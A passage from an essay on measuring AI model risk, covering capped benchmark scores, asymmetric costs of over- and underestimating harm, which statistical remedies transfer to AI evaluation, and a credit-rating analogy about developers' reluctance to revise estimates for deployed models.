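Capped scores cause a similar problem. Suppose skill follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test measures it perfectly up to 1 but gives everyone above that a score of 1. The people at the cap have an average skill of about 1.5, so their score should be corrected upwards. Shrinking it with a slope of 0.6 would instead lower it to 0.6. Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench likewise sets only a lower limit on its skill at that kind of task.

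### When one kind of error costs more

The schools study counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. That may be reasonable for an official tracking average test scores. But overestimating the risk from a dangerous AI model leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while underestimating it can leave people exposed to an attack.

If each point of underestimation does U units of harm and each point of overestimation does V, the best single figure is the one with a probability of U ÷ (U + V) of being at or above the true value. When underestimating is nine times as harmful, that probability is 90%. If the errors in the adjusted estimate of 41.5% follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best figure for a decision is then about 54%. This is slightly above the 52.5% before any adjustment, so a safety margin can cancel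 the whole correction.

This is a reason to report a range instead of a single number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* already produces a distribution of yearly damage. Someone setting safeguards can choose a cautious figure from it, while someone comparing average costs can use a central one.

The experts' ranges may still be too narrow. They all see the same benchmark score, so if it is inflated or capped, they may all make the same mistake. Their disagreement then reflects different views about criminals and malware, but not the chance that the score is wrong. Anyone using the estimate has to add a margin for that error, and without audited pairs its size is a matter of judgement.

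### Which remedies transfer

The table compares what each remedy needs with what AI evaluators have.

| Remedy | What it needs | Transferable to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on recent outcomes | Enough known outcomes since behaviour changed | No, for most serious harms |
| Changing the indicator | A new mapping, finished before the new benchmark saturates | Conditionally |
| Acting on a forecast of harm | Frequent outcomes that the forecaster does not control | Conditionally, for common harms only |
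| Shrinkage | Many audited models, a stable regime, and scores that are not suppressed or capped | Conditionally, and the conditions are not yet met |
| Floors and margins | Agreement on how cautious to be | Yes |

Researchers can ask the experts again after a new model comes out, instead of refitting. This can bring in new evidence, but it is slow and replaces one set of judgements with another. According to the methodology, biological weapons are a partial exception to the lack of outcome data, since the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit applies to the period before the newest models existed, so it is more useful for estimating the starting figure than the effect of AI.

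Replacing a benchmark would work better if testers ran the old and new benchmarks on the same models before either was saturated. They could then check whether the new mapping gives similar harm estimates for models the experts have already considered. Once the old benchmark is saturated, the new mapping has to start from expert judgement alone.

Governments could act on forecasts of common harms such as online fraud, provided someone outside the AI companies counted the cases. The methodology suggests a simple check of this kind, in which a model's makers review it if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly totals show no effect. The check would catch a large overestimate of a common harm but would do little to reveal an underestimate of a rare one.

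A floor on safeguards could work now, such as a rule that a new model must have at least the safeguards of the developer's previous one unless outside testers show it is less dangerous. A low score on the developer's own tests would not be enough to justify weaker safeguards. The rule would sometimes burden a harmless model, and it would carry over any mistake the developer had made about the earlier one.

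Evaluators also have to apply whichever remedy they choose to AI models already in use. Standard & Poor's did not re-rate its old bonds with each new rating model. Raiter says senior managers resisted doing so because ratings would have become more volatile and the agency might have lost revenue. He thinks re-rating would have led to downgrades in 2005, two years before the agency's mass downgrade. An AI developer that revises its harm mapping has a similar reason to apply the revision only to its next model, since a higher harm estimate for the current one could mean restricting a product that customers already pay for.
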